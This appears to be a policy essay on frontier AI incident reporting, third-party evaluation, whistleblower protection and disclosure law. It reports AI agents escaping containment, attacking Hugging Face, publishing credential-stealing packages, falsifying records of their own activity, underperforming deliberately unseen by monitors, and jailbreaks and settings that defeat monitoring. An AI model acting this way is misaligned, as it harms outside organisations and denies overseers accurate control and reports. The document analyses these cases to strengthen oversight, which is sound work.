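In California, only the deception trigger could apply, because the others depend on death, injury or catastrophic damage and the published accounts mention none. The exception for tests designed to provoke deception would not have helped OpenAI, since the agent was doing an ordinary training task. But getting past a restriction is not the same as deceiving the developer, and OpenAI could argue that a visit to a chatbot did not show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A critic could answer that a model getting past its containment does show such a risk. OpenAI probably did not have to report the incident, and the result would be the same under the New York and Illinois laws once they are in force.

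The EU rules are harder to apply. The agent may have used a service that is open to anyone, in which case it did not break into another organisation's system. Calling the failure of OpenAI's own containment a serious cybersecurity breach would stretch the phrase. OpenAI might also argue that an internal research model is not on the European market.

Under the FRONTIER bill, whether OpenAI had to report would depend on whether it had lost control of the model, and the July text does not define "loss of control". OpenAI could argue that it stayed in control because it stopped the run. However, TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports in its headline that a kill switch failed. A model doing what its restrictions are meant to prevent is out of control in the ordinary sense, at least for a while, so the better reading is that a report would have been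 due. If OpenAI understood on the day what had happened, the deadline would have been 23 September.

Moran's bill gives the clearest answer, because it expressly covers attempts to circumvent safeguards and to gain unauthorised access to systems.

| Rule | Report required? | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Probably not | Whether the agent deceived OpenAI, and how much this raised catastrophic risk |
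| New York and Illinois laws | Probably not, and neither is in force yet | The same |
| EU Code of Practice | Doubtful | Whether this was a "serious cybersecurity breach", and whether the rules reach an internal model |
| FRONTIER bill | Probably, if it were law | The meaning of "loss of control" |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Yes, if it were law | Whether the Commerce Secretary had designated the model |

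These accounts omit the model's training compute, which matters because the state laws and the FRONTIER bill apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. They also omit when staff first noticed the breach, which would affect every deadline, and whether the agent did anything to hide its actions. A regulator could ask OpenAI for these facts, but only if it had the power and a reason to do so.

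### The attack on Hugging Face and the gap in the EU duty

When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the public first heard about it from Hugging Face, and OpenAI published its own account five days later. A victim can describe what happened to its own systems, but it may not know whose model was responsible and can't explain how the model escaped. Other companies that might have been at risk needed the developer's account just as urgently.

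According to Cal OES, California's portal accepts confidential reports from the public, so Hugging Face could have reported the attack itself. But SB 53 requires officials to review developers' reports and only allows them to review everyone else's. A report from a company whose systems an AI agent has attacked surely deserves the same attention as a developer's.

OpenAI did disclose the attack to the EU's AI Office, but LawAI argues that this is weaker evidence in favor of the European rules than it seems. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report "serious incidents", but lawmakers wrote that definition for AI systems, meaning finished products, before they added rules on the underlying models. The definition covers death or serious harm to health, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights law, and serious harm to property or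 the environment. Only harm to property plausibly fits the Hugging Face attack, but "property" here appears to mean physical objects. On a literal reading, an attack that damages only computer systems may not be a serious incident.

The Commission has tried to fix this in its guidelines, which, like the Code of Practice, treat serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents. Neither document binds a court or makes clear whether the rule covers attacks by a model as well as attacks on one. LawAI thinks it covers both, partly because the guidelines mention "self-exfiltration", in which the model itself copies its weights out of a secure environment. It also argues that courts should interpret the reporting duty in light of its purpose, which is to keep regulators informed about dangerous models. The Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents does not help because, as Freshfields'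 *EU AI Act unpacked 30* notes, it covers only high-risk AI systems.

The Act mainly covers models on the EU market, and OpenAI said the model chiefly responsible was "not intended for public release". But GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on 9 July during the incident, was also involved. LawAI thinks Sol's involvement brought the whole incident under the Act, including the internal model's part in it. If OpenAI had used only internal models, it would have had a much stronger argument for not reporting the incident.

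Two other cases suggest that this is a practical problem. In May 2026, OpenAI agents flooded RubyGems, a public software repository, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI did not report this to the AI Office. In June, an Australian government health portal was breached, and OpenAI has not said whether it reported that incident. Both cases became public after the Hugging Face attack.

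LawAI suggests that legal uncertainty may partly explain OpenAI's silence. That is plausible, but OpenAI may also have been slow to learn what its agents had done, or may have thought the RubyGems episode too minor to report. It also faced little risk of enforcement at the time. The Commission's enforcement powers began only on 2 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), so the next such incident will be a better test of the duty to report.

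California has a similar gap. LawAI reports that roughly 700 agents took part in the Hugging Face attack and that some falsified records of their own activity. The falsification could meet SB 53's deception trigger, but only if it also showed materially increased catastrophic risk. The state's Executive Order N-9-26 has since directed officials to recommend a new incident definition that covers events like this one. LawAI wants the definition to list events a developer can observe, such as a model circumventing its controls or carrying out a cyberattack by itself, whether or not anyone is harmed. LawAI's proposal would also cover all of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, including those below the compute threshold.

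These are good proposals. A company can tell far more easily whether a model left its test environment than how much the risk of catastrophe has risen, and an investigator can check the company's answer later.

### What aviation can teach AI regulators

People who want better incident reporting often point to aviation. In the United States, pilots and air traffic controllers can confidentially report mistakes to a programme run by NASA, which removes identifying details before sharing the lessons. If someone reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty, though not for crimes or accidents. After a crash, a separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board, can compel people to testify and hand over records. It publishes its view of the cause but does not fine anyone.

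Each part supports the others. Pilots report near misses because they have little to lose, and investigators can find out what happened even if an airline would rather they didn't. Because the Board is separate from the regulator, it can also criticise the regulator's rules.

AI law has adopted only parts of this. The FRONTIER bill, as introduced, would create a confidential reporting channel but no investigators with the power to demand evidence about an incident. Moran's bill includes subpoena power, but only to check whether companies have complied with the reporting duty. California's attorney general could subpoena OpenAI under general powers, but LawAI recommends giving the Office of Emergency Services its own authority to examine systems, question witnesses and publish findings. Developers would have to preserve the evidence for five years.

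An investigator also needs a statutory basis. The Cyber Safety Review Board, created in 2022 and modeled on the aviation board, published a useful report on a breach at Microsoft. But it existed under an executive order and had no subpoena power. The Department of Homeland Security disbanded it in January 2025, while it was investigating the hacking of American telephone companies.

NASA's aviation programme is an imperfect model for AI incident reporting because it mainly protects individuals who admit their own errors, while an AI incident report comes from a company that may have saved money by taking the risk. Forgiving a company for leaving its test environment insecure could weaken the incentive to be careful, whereas forgiving a tired pilot does the public little harm. Reports from a handful of developers are also much harder to anonymise than reports from thousands of pilots.

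AI incidents can also be harder to detect and explain than aircraft crashes. An AI agent can leave its environment without anybody noticing, and may conceal what it did. Crash investigators can recover a broken part and compare it with others of the same type, but people investigating an AI model may be able to replay the events and still not know why it acted as it did. The developer may also have replaced the model before they finish. Aviation is therefore a better guide to how to encourage and investigate reports than to how quickly reporting would make AI safer.

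### Candour and volume

Companies can fairly object that reporting puts candid developers at a disadvantage. A developer with good monitoring finds more incidents than a careless one, and looks worse if both report what they find. Its reports may also give evidence to people who want to sue it. California sued OpenAI within four months of the Hugging Face attack.

But OpenAI could not have avoided that attention by staying quiet, because Hugging Face had already published its account. A legal duty to report also makes candour less of a disadvantage, since every covered company must make the same reports. LawAI would add a duty to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, so that a developer could not avoid reporting them by failing to look.

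Some protection for companies that report promptly is still worthwhile. The Commission says that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, act legal doubts whether this principle will hold in practice. LawAI suggests that the AI Office could treat companies that report all their incidents as acting in good faith and focus on monitoring rather than sanctioning them.

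Moran's bill offers far more protection. Nobody could use a report as evidence against the company that filed it, and no government could use the information to regulate that company or bring an enforcement action against it. The bill makes exceptions for responding to a danger and enforcing the reporting duty, and the company would remain liable if the evidence came from elsewhere. The protection is still too broad, because it covers late reports and, unlike the aviation programme, deliberate violations. A better rule would protect a prompt and honest report from use as evidence, reduce the penalty for an unintentional failure, and leave officials free to investigate the conduct and change the rules.

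Regulators could also receive more reports than they can read. If each of five developers ran a million agent sessions a day, and the agent tried to bypass a restriction in one session in 100,000, there would be 10 attempts a day per company and 18,250 a year across all five. Moran's bill covers attempts, so it might require a separate report on each one unless the Commerce Secretary narrowed the rule. If one attempt in a thousand succeeded, a small expert team could properly examine the 18 or so successful attempts each year.

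A regulator can learn about near misses without a separate file on every failed attempt, as these invented figures illustrate. Developers could report each successful escape, theft of weights or attack on outsiders within 72 hours, along with any near miss in which only luck prevented serious harm. They could report attempts that safeguards stopped as a quarterly total, with a few representative examples. Officials would also need the number of sessions, since a company that doubled its use of agents would probably see more attempts even if its models had not become worse.

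Inspectors should also be careful when interpreting a fall in reported escapes. A developer can make escapes rarer by training a model not to attempt them, but the same training might teach the model to attempt them only when it thinks nobody is watching. Inspectors would have to test the monitoring itself, for example by staging escapes and counting how many the company catches.

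## When a disclosure can be believed

If a company discloses three incidents, a reader can ask whether all three happened, whether there were others, and whether the three are consistent with the company's view that its models are safe. These are separate questions because a true statement can still omit something important, and a complete account may not support the company's conclusion.

### True statements that mislead

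OpenAI reported that less than 0.1% of its internal agent traffic escaped monitoring. That figure may well be accurate for the activity OpenAI counted. But *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) points out that the monitors that read the written reasoning of OpenAI's models did not run on the cybersecurity tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face. Anyone who relied on the percentage would have badly underestimated the chance of an unnoticed attack.

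A company can also leave something out by accident. On 30 July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, its staff found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a later search of 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. The July statement was true and apparently honest, but Anthropic learned that it was incomplete only because it was preparing records for an outsider.

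The hardest question is often whether the evidence supports the conclusion. Suppose a company truthfully reports that its monitors catch 80% of harmful actions by its internal agents. If an agent attempts ten such actions, and the monitors have an independent 80% chance of catching each one, the chance of catching all ten is 0.8^10, or about 11%, and the chance of missing all ten is 0.2^10, or about one in ten million. The figure therefore supports the claim that the company would notice a persistently misbehaving agent, but not that the agent could do no harm.

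Even the reassuring half of this calculation assumes the ten chances are independent, which they may not be. Charnock and colleagues recount that METR found basic jailbreaks reliably fooled Anthropic's monitors, even when the monitor had a warning about the attack. An agent that discovered such a jailbreak could use it every time.

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) wrote in its original review, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." This does not mean METR thought the risk was high. A conclusion can be correct even if the published argument for it is weak, but readers then have to rely on the company's judgement.

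### What outsiders can check with more access

Anyone can learn a lot by carefully reading what companies publish. Zhu found more than a hundred unannounced changes to safety frameworks this way, and the Midas Project based its complaint against OpenAI on the company's own publications. But a reader cannot discover a test that a company ran and never mentioned, and many claims are too vague to check. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, calls companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI "far too high-level and imprecise" to verify or disprove.

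Testing a released model through its public interface can prove that something is possible. If a tester gets dangerous instructions out of the model, its safeguards have failed, even if the developer claimed in the system card that they work. A tester who gets nothing has learned much less, because the model may lack the knowledge or a filter may have blocked the answer. Unreleased models can't be tested this way. The developer can also suspend the account of anyone who probes its safeguards, so some researchers have proposed legal protection for good-faith testing.

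A developer can give evaluators a version of its model with the safeguards off, as OpenAI did for SecureBio. Testing that version is the best way to find out what a thief could do with the model weights, or an employee with an unrestricted version. It does not show what the model is allowed to do inside the company or who monitors it. The model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. OpenAI found that its Astra model, when prompted to underperform deliberately, could do so in ways that were missed by monitors designed to detect this.

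Testing only the finished model can also miss warning signs that appeared earlier. While OpenAI was training o3 to be more capable, the rate at which the model mentioned that it might be in a test rose from 2% to more than 20%. Charnock and colleagues warn that signs of deceptive behaviour can increase during training and then disappear from view if the model stops writing down the reasoning behind that behaviour. To notice this, an evaluator would need versions of the model saved partway through training.

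Internal records let an evaluator compare a company's public claims with the evidence behind them. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI answered a detailed questionnaire about their internal use of AI, and METR could publish the report without their approval. But the company usually selects the files, and the records can be wrong even if the company is honest. When METR and Redwood Research, another safety research group, investigated the agents that attacked Hugging Face, they estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts, and found signs of falsified records in roughly 7% of the transcripts they reviewed.

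Evaluators get the deepest access by working inside the company. In an embedded assessment, independent evaluators usually work in the developer's offices, with about the same access to systems, staff and documents as employees who do similar work. In the first such assessment, a pilot at Anthropic in March 2026, METR's David Rein found that changing a single setting made the monitoring system misclassify an agent's traffic, so that it was much less likely to be monitored. The system also missed the work of subagents, which an agent starts to carry out parts of a task. METR described the classification weakness as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

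Embedded evaluators can test whether safeguards work in practice, question the people who run them, and notice when staff depart from written policy. They still may not see everything. The Hugging Face investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI and stayed for six, but they could not query the model involved or examine infrastructure data directly. They had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message board entries to analyse, so they delegated much of the work to AI agents, which were often unreliable. The AI analysis cost roughly $400,000.

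Even an embedded evaluator who knows everything the company knows may be unable to rule out hidden harmful aims in a capable model, because nobody has a settled method for doing so. Findings also go out of date as the company changes its models and monitoring. Charnock and colleagues therefore recommend continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. The developer could redact sensitive facts from these reports but not unfavourable findings.

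Charnock and colleagues also want a procedure for when a developer ignores a serious finding. Evaluators would first go to a senior employee responsible for safety, then to the board or another oversight body, and then to a government body if nothing else worked. METR's public report on its pilot described no such procedure, although Anthropic acted quickly on some serious findings.

Inspectors already work inside American meat plants, nuclear power stations and the largest banks. The nuclear regulator keeps at least two at each power station. But these inspectors represent a government that can stop the work, while a private evaluator can only advise or complain.

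### METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report

Anthropic claimed in its August 2026 risk report that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. On 20 October, METR published a review of this claim, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. They did not have the employee-like access that Anthropic had announced five days before the review was published.

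Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and much less on safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

The reasons for a conclusion matter as much as the conclusion. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) combines several claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe misalignment throughout a model is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that the company's protections would probably limit many kinds of harm. Readers could treat these as separate layers of protection, where the others would hold if one failed. METR relied mostly on the models not being capable enough, a layer that weakens as models improve. At the pace of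 improvement METR estimated in November, a judgement from July may not stay valid for long.

The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. They led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good security reasons to withhold them, but it could still have told the public how weak the monitoring was. A redaction that makes the remaining text more reassuring than the full text is misleading, even if every redacted sentence was sensitive.

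Anthropic had the right to redact METR's review or veto its publication, but did neither. METR says it made only minor changes after Anthropic's feedback and did not alter any conclusions. This counts in Anthropic's favour. Still, if companies can block reviews, the public may see only favourable or mildly critical ones. A developer should have to announce each review when it begins, so that outsiders can ask about any that are never published.

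### What the laws require

| Rule | Outside assessment | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Optional, but large developers must disclose how they use it | In force |
| EU Code of Practice | Independent tests of models with systemic risk, with exceptions | In use by signatories |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yearly independent audit of large developers | Audit duty starts 1 January 2028 |
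| FRONTIER bill (July text) | Yearly audit of large developers; continuous assessment of very large ones by a licensed body | Not law |
| California AB 1 | Evaluators embedded in the company | Introduced on 7 December |

Under SB 53, a large developer can comply by reporting that no outside assessors took part. This at least makes the lack of outside checks visible, which may embarrass the company if its competitors all use them.

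The EU Code requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test their models, with two exceptions. One is for a model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model. The other is for a developer that searches early for qualified evaluators and finds none, though it must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The second exception is understandable because few organisations can do this work, but it would be easy to abuse if a developer could set terms that no serious evaluator would accept and then report that its search had failed.

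Illinois goes further by requiring large developers to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit". This will be the first such duty for frontier AI in the United States, unless a federal law displaces it before then. But the auditor checks compliance with the statute's requirements for large developers, which centre on the company's own framework, even if that framework is vague. Such an audit can establish that a company's account of its own conduct is true, but not that its models are safe enough to use.

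The Illinois law doesn't stop anyone from calling themselves an AI auditor. The FRONTIER bill would address this by licensing auditing bodies, so the government could require expertise and revoke the licences of auditors that overlooked obvious problems. But strict conditions might leave only two or three eligible organisations, which developers could hardly do without and officials would hesitate to punish.

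California's AB 1, the AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act, would rewrite SB 53. Assembly Member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced it, and Assembly Speaker Robert Rivas is a co-author. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, summarises it as SB 53 with embedded evaluators and "actual enforcement". The bill would lower the compute threshold to 10^25 operations, the same as the EU's, and treat recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk. Mowshowitz strongly endorses it, though he expects the legislature to fix some technical problems.

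Attorney General Rob Bonta, the state's Department of Justice and the advocacy group Encode are co-sponsoring AB 1. Bonta's support matters because his office would presumably have to use the new powers, and it is already suing OpenAI. Some staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also welcomed the bill, but that doesn't mean their employers support it. A lower threshold would cover more developers, so the state would need many more evaluators than METR and its few peers can supply today.

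### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The Illinois law has the developer retain its own auditor, so the developer can look for one with a reputation for leniency.

There is good evidence from pollution auditing that auditors' incentives affect what they report. The economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues ran an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants normally hired and paid their own auditors. For some plants, the researchers had auditors assigned at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors reported pollution more truthfully, and the plants then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show which of them mattered most. Measuring smoke is also much easier than judging whether an AI model is safe, but that probably makes an AI auditor's incentives more important, because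 a lenient judgement is harder to detect.

METR avoids the most obvious conflict of interest by running on donations, though AI companies give it access to their models and free usage. Charnock and colleagues would also rule out payments that depend on the result, and Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate. Anthropic has engaged SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as well as METR, so it no longer relies on one organisation's opinion, but it still chose all three.

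*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to step aside, that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR.

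METR's record since then makes the worry about social ties look less serious, because its October review did not go easy on Anthropic. The worry about authority is stronger, because a developer can withdraw access from even a fearless evaluator the day after a damaging finding. A law that guaranteed access would solve this problem, whereas choosing only evaluators with no friends in the industry would exclude many of the people who understand the technology.

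A regulator could choose each evaluator from an approved list and pay a set fee from a fund that all large developers pay into. New York will similarly require large developers to share the costs of its new AI office. A second evaluator could recheck a sample of the work. Evaluators could also wait a year before taking a job with a developer they had assessed, as some senior American bank examiners must before working for a bank they have supervised.

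As a further safeguard, Cotra suggests that evaluators publish as much of their evidence as they can. Other scientists could then judge whether an evaluator had done a good job, and companies would gain less from choosing a friendly one. Cotra also thinks publication would help companies learn from each other's methods, which they find very hard to share privately. But evaluators can publish only what developers let them, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative in November. Where publication really is too dangerous, a second evaluator with the same access would be the best substitute.

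### Employees and the OpenAI dismissals

Employees often know about a problem long before any evaluator does. They can also tell an investigator which file to ask for. But they risk their jobs by speaking up, so how useful they are as a check depends on how well they are protected.

SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics wanted. A software engineer who happened to find faked test results might have to rely on California's general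 whistleblower law, which protects people who report suspected violations of the law but not those who report a danger that is legal.

Whistleblower protection also depends on who receives the report. SB 53 protects reports to the attorney general, to federal authorities, and to people inside the company with authority over the employee or the problem, but it does not list outside evaluators. The EU's general whistleblower rules have applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and they also cover contractors.

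OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 shows why the omission of evaluators could matter. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI announced on 9 October that it had fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the stated problem was how communication with METR was handled, and that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the researchers said they feared that what OpenAI had said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

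Both accounts could be partly true. The researchers may have broken a rule about sensitive information in conversations their work required, and OpenAI has a legitimate interest in controlling what information leaves the company. An independent investigator would need to see the messages and the policy, and to know what managers had told the researchers they could share.

Whichever account is right, the dismissals may make other employees afraid to talk to independent evaluators. That would make the employee-like access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently promised evaluators much less useful. Charnock and colleagues had already worried that employees might censor themselves around evaluators or move sensitive conversations elsewhere. Developers should therefore make a written agreement with evaluators in advance about what staff may tell them, and give every employee a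 copy. Lawmakers could add approved evaluators to the list of people to whom an employee may safely report a danger, and extend the protection to everyone who works on frontier models.

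## Should disclosure be required by law?

Developers have let evaluators into their offices, published bad test results and described their own accidents, often without any legal duty to do so. A reasonable person might therefore ask why governments need to compel disclosure at all. The argument that they do has five premises:

1. Developers hold information that other people need to judge severe risks.
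2. They will not disclose enough of it unless they have to.
3. Disclosure changes what companies or governments do.
4. The benefits exceed the costs in money, trade secrets, security and false reassurance.
5. The state has the legal power to compel disclosure.

Anyone who rejects one of the first four should probably oppose requiring disclosure by law. The fifth is a legal question, and it is hardest in the United States, where the Constitution limits the government's power to make companies speak.

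### What outsiders cannot learn by themselves

In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter safety bill, SB 1047, and asked three scholars for advice on how to govern AI. The result was Bommasani, Singer and colleagues' *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). It describes "systemic opacity" in the industry and identifies gaps in what outsiders know about how developers acquire data, protect their models, test them before release and track their effects afterwards. The report endorses no particular bill. Its "trust but verify" approach lets companies design their own safety practices, but calls for published information, whistleblower protection, outside evaluation and incident reports so that outsiders can check those practices.

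Tobacco is the standard warning from another industry. Cigarette companies' own scientists had evidence that smoking caused cancer long before the companies admitted it.

Disclosure can still be useful if, as a sceptic might object, AI developers are in a different position because they don't know how dangerous their models are either. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that there is no rigorous science of AI evaluation yet. A company's guess may not help much, but a government that knows the company is guessing can fund better tests or ask for a wider margin of safety. Developers also know plain facts that need little interpretation, such as how fast their unreleased models are improving. METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress rose when it included unreleased models.

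In the Carnegie Endowment's follow-up, Scott Singer, Ziosi and eleven others argue that policymakers face an "evidence dilemma", because early rules may entrench bad policies and late ones may leave society exposed. A disclosure law produces evidence while legislators decide what else to do, and a mistaken reporting rule is easier to undo than a mistaken ban. This is a good argument as long as the evidence is informative, which depends on companies running the right tests.

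Several contributors have since changed jobs. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the 2025 report and worked on the follow-up, is now at Anthropic, and another contributor to the follow-up is now at the California office that receives the reports. The field is small, and these moves don't make the argument wrong.

The first premise is the most secure of the five. Even people who think the risks are exaggerated need companies' data to show it.

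### Why companies might disclose without a law

The best argument against the second premise comes from economics. In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that, under certain conditions, companies will disclose everything voluntarily because customers will assume the worst about any that stay silent.

Suppose five developers have safety scores of 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100. Each knows its own score. Customers know the five scores but not which developer has which, and they pay more for a safer product. A developer can publish its score for free or say nothing, but it cannot lie.

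If nobody publishes, customers treat every developer as average, with a score of 50. The developers with 75 and 100 do better by publishing. Customers then know that the silent ones average only 25, so the developer with 50 publishes too, and the process continues:

| Developers still silent | Score customers assume for each | Who gains by publishing |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 25, 50, 75, 100 | 50 | 75 and 100 |
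| 0, 25, 50 | 25 | 50 |
| 0, 25 | 12.5 | 25 |
| 0 | 0 | Nobody |

Economists use the term "unravelling" for a process in which developers disclose voluntarily, one after another, until only the worst is silent. People can then infer from its silence that it is the worst. If markets worked like this, a disclosure law would add nothing.

Companies often don't disclose unfavourable information voluntarily. Before the United States made nutrition labels compulsory in 1994, makers of low-fat salad dressings put the fat content on the bottle, and most makers of fattier dressings did not. In a study published in 2000, the economist Alan Mathios found that the fattiest dressings lost market share once they had to carry a label, so shoppers evidently had not assumed the worst about unlabelled bottles.

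For frontier AI, at least four of the conditions fail.

**Customers can't verify the claims.** If a developer with a score of 25 can claim 90 and nobody can check, customers learn nothing from a published score, and an honest developer gains little by publishing one. Customers can't check many statements about AI safety either.

**Disclosure can hurt the developer.** Suppose that publishing loses a developer the equivalent of 15 points, through staff time, lawsuits or lost secrets. The developer with 50 still publishes, because it ends up with 35 instead of the 25 that customers would otherwise assume. But the developer with 25 would get only 10 by publishing, compared with 12.5 by staying silent. The two least safe developers, which the public most needs to hear from, therefore stay silent.

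**Some developers don't know their own score.** Suppose there are ten developers, two at each safety score of 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100, and only one in each pair has tested its model. The five untested developers have nothing to publish, and their scores average 50. Outsiders can't tell them apart from developers that tested and stayed silent, so the tested developers with 0 and 25 publish nothing either. The seven silent developers average 275/7, or about 39, so the tested developer with 25 looks much safer than it is. A developer that expects a bad result also has a reason not to test.

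Most of the people a catastrophe would harm are not the developer's customers, so customers may not pay enough extra for a safer model to make voluntary disclosure worthwhile for the developer.

These failures are consistent with how companies behave. In 2025, companies scored an average of about 41 out of 100 on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, and some disclosed less than they had the year before. The leading developers publish a lot, including embarrassing results, but they can stop at any time, and their disclosures provide no information about the companies that publish little.

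Under the model, a milder remedy than mandatory disclosure would be for a government to make every developer run a standard test and punish false statements about the result, but leave publication voluntary. Developers would then know their scores and could make believable claims, so silence would look suspicious again. This might work for business customers who read contracts carefully. It wouldn't make other customers care about strangers, so the second premise holds for catastrophic risk even if it fails for ordinary product quality.

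### What happened in other industries

Los Angeles County's restaurant grades, which Fung and colleagues admire, used to be the best evidence for the third premise. Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie reported in 2003 that after the county introduced the grades, hygiene scores rose, diners began to favor cleaner restaurants, and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20%. They argued that diners switching to cleaner restaurants could not explain the whole fall, so restaurants must have become cleaner.

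In 2019, Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader reanalysed the health result with more hospital data and found that it did not hold up. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit Southern California before the grades began, and the earlier study had credited the grades with the return to normal that followed. Other Southern Californian counties that had not changed their grading showed the same apparent effect. Ho later became a senior adviser on the California AI report, so one can doubt this famous example and still favour transparency.

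The reanalysis removes the best evidence that disclosure improved the outcome people cared about, though grades may still have led restaurants to clean their kitchens. The same caution applies to AI, where a year with few incidents after a new disclosure law would prove very little about whether the law worked.

Factory pollution offers better evidence. Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory in 1986, after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands. Factories had to report how much of each listed chemical they released every year, and the government published the figures by plant. James Hamilton found that the reporting companies' share prices fell when the first figures came out in 1989. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen found that the companies whose shares fell most later cut their emissions more than others in their industries. Between 1988 and 1999, reported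 releases of the original chemicals fell by nearly half.

Some of this decline was not real. Plants had to report a chemical only if they used more than a certain amount, and Lori Bennear calculated that plants dropping below that level might account for up to 40% of the apparent fall in Massachusetts. Hamilton and Scott de Marchi later found that air monitors did not always confirm the large drops that companies reported. Governments also tightened pollution rules in the same years. Frontier AI laws could have the same threshold problem, since a developer can train a model with slightly less than 10^26 operations and be left out of the figures.

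There is similar evidence on greenhouse gases. In a November 2026 ruling on California's climate disclosure laws, a federal appeals court credited studies in which companies cut emissions by roughly 7% to 8% after reporting became mandatory, according to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026).

On the other side, Shen and colleagues cite Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, who argue that most people neither understand nor use the large volume of information that disclosure laws produce. This is a strong objection to a law that relies on ordinary readers, but a weaker one to the pollution inventory, whose main readers were investors, journalists and the companies' own managers. The pollution and climate rules also each produced a number that anyone could compare between companies and from year to year. Most AI disclosures lack such a number. A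 safety framework, for example, is a long document in the company's own words. The evidence from other industries therefore supports reporting escapes, test scores and the share of code changes that humans review much more strongly than it supports publishing plans.

Disclosure can also change policy. News of the attack on Hugging Face led California to reconsider its definition of an incident and to sue OpenAI. But Hugging Face disclosed the attack first, and the attack fell outside SB 53's reporting rules. The case is therefore good evidence that a better disclosure law could influence policy, but it does little to show that the present laws are doing so.

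### What disclosure costs

Estimates of the cost of disclosure laws are more modest than industry groups' regular warnings suggest. Opponents of California's climate disclosure laws said they would impose "massive costs", as Stempel (2026) reports in *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws*. When the US Securities and Exchange Commission proposed a climate disclosure rule in 2022, it estimated that a larger company would pay about $640,000 in the first year and $530,000 a year after that. A 2021 study for the European Commission estimated that an AI company without a quality management system would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and about €71,000 a year to maintain it. That study concerned products such as hiring software, and frontier developers have much more to test and explain.

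A deliberately high estimate of a frontier developer's disclosure costs might include 15 full-time staff at $400,000 each and $2 million for outside evaluators, or $8 million a year. That is 1.6% of revenue for a company at California's $500 million threshold and 0.16% for one with $5 billion. A careful company would run most of the tests anyway, so much of this spending isn't due to disclosure.

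Whether $8 million is worth spending depends on the size of the danger. If ten developers each paid that much, they would spend $80 million a year. For the smallest disaster that meets the $1 billion definition, disclosure would have to cut the yearly chance by 8 percentage points to justify that cost, which is hard to believe. For a disaster that cost $100 billion, a cut of 0.08 percentage points, or one chance in 1,250, would be enough. The case on cost grounds therefore depends on very large disasters. Few frontier developers say their own technology makes such disasters practically impossible, but people who believe they are can consistently oppose the laws.

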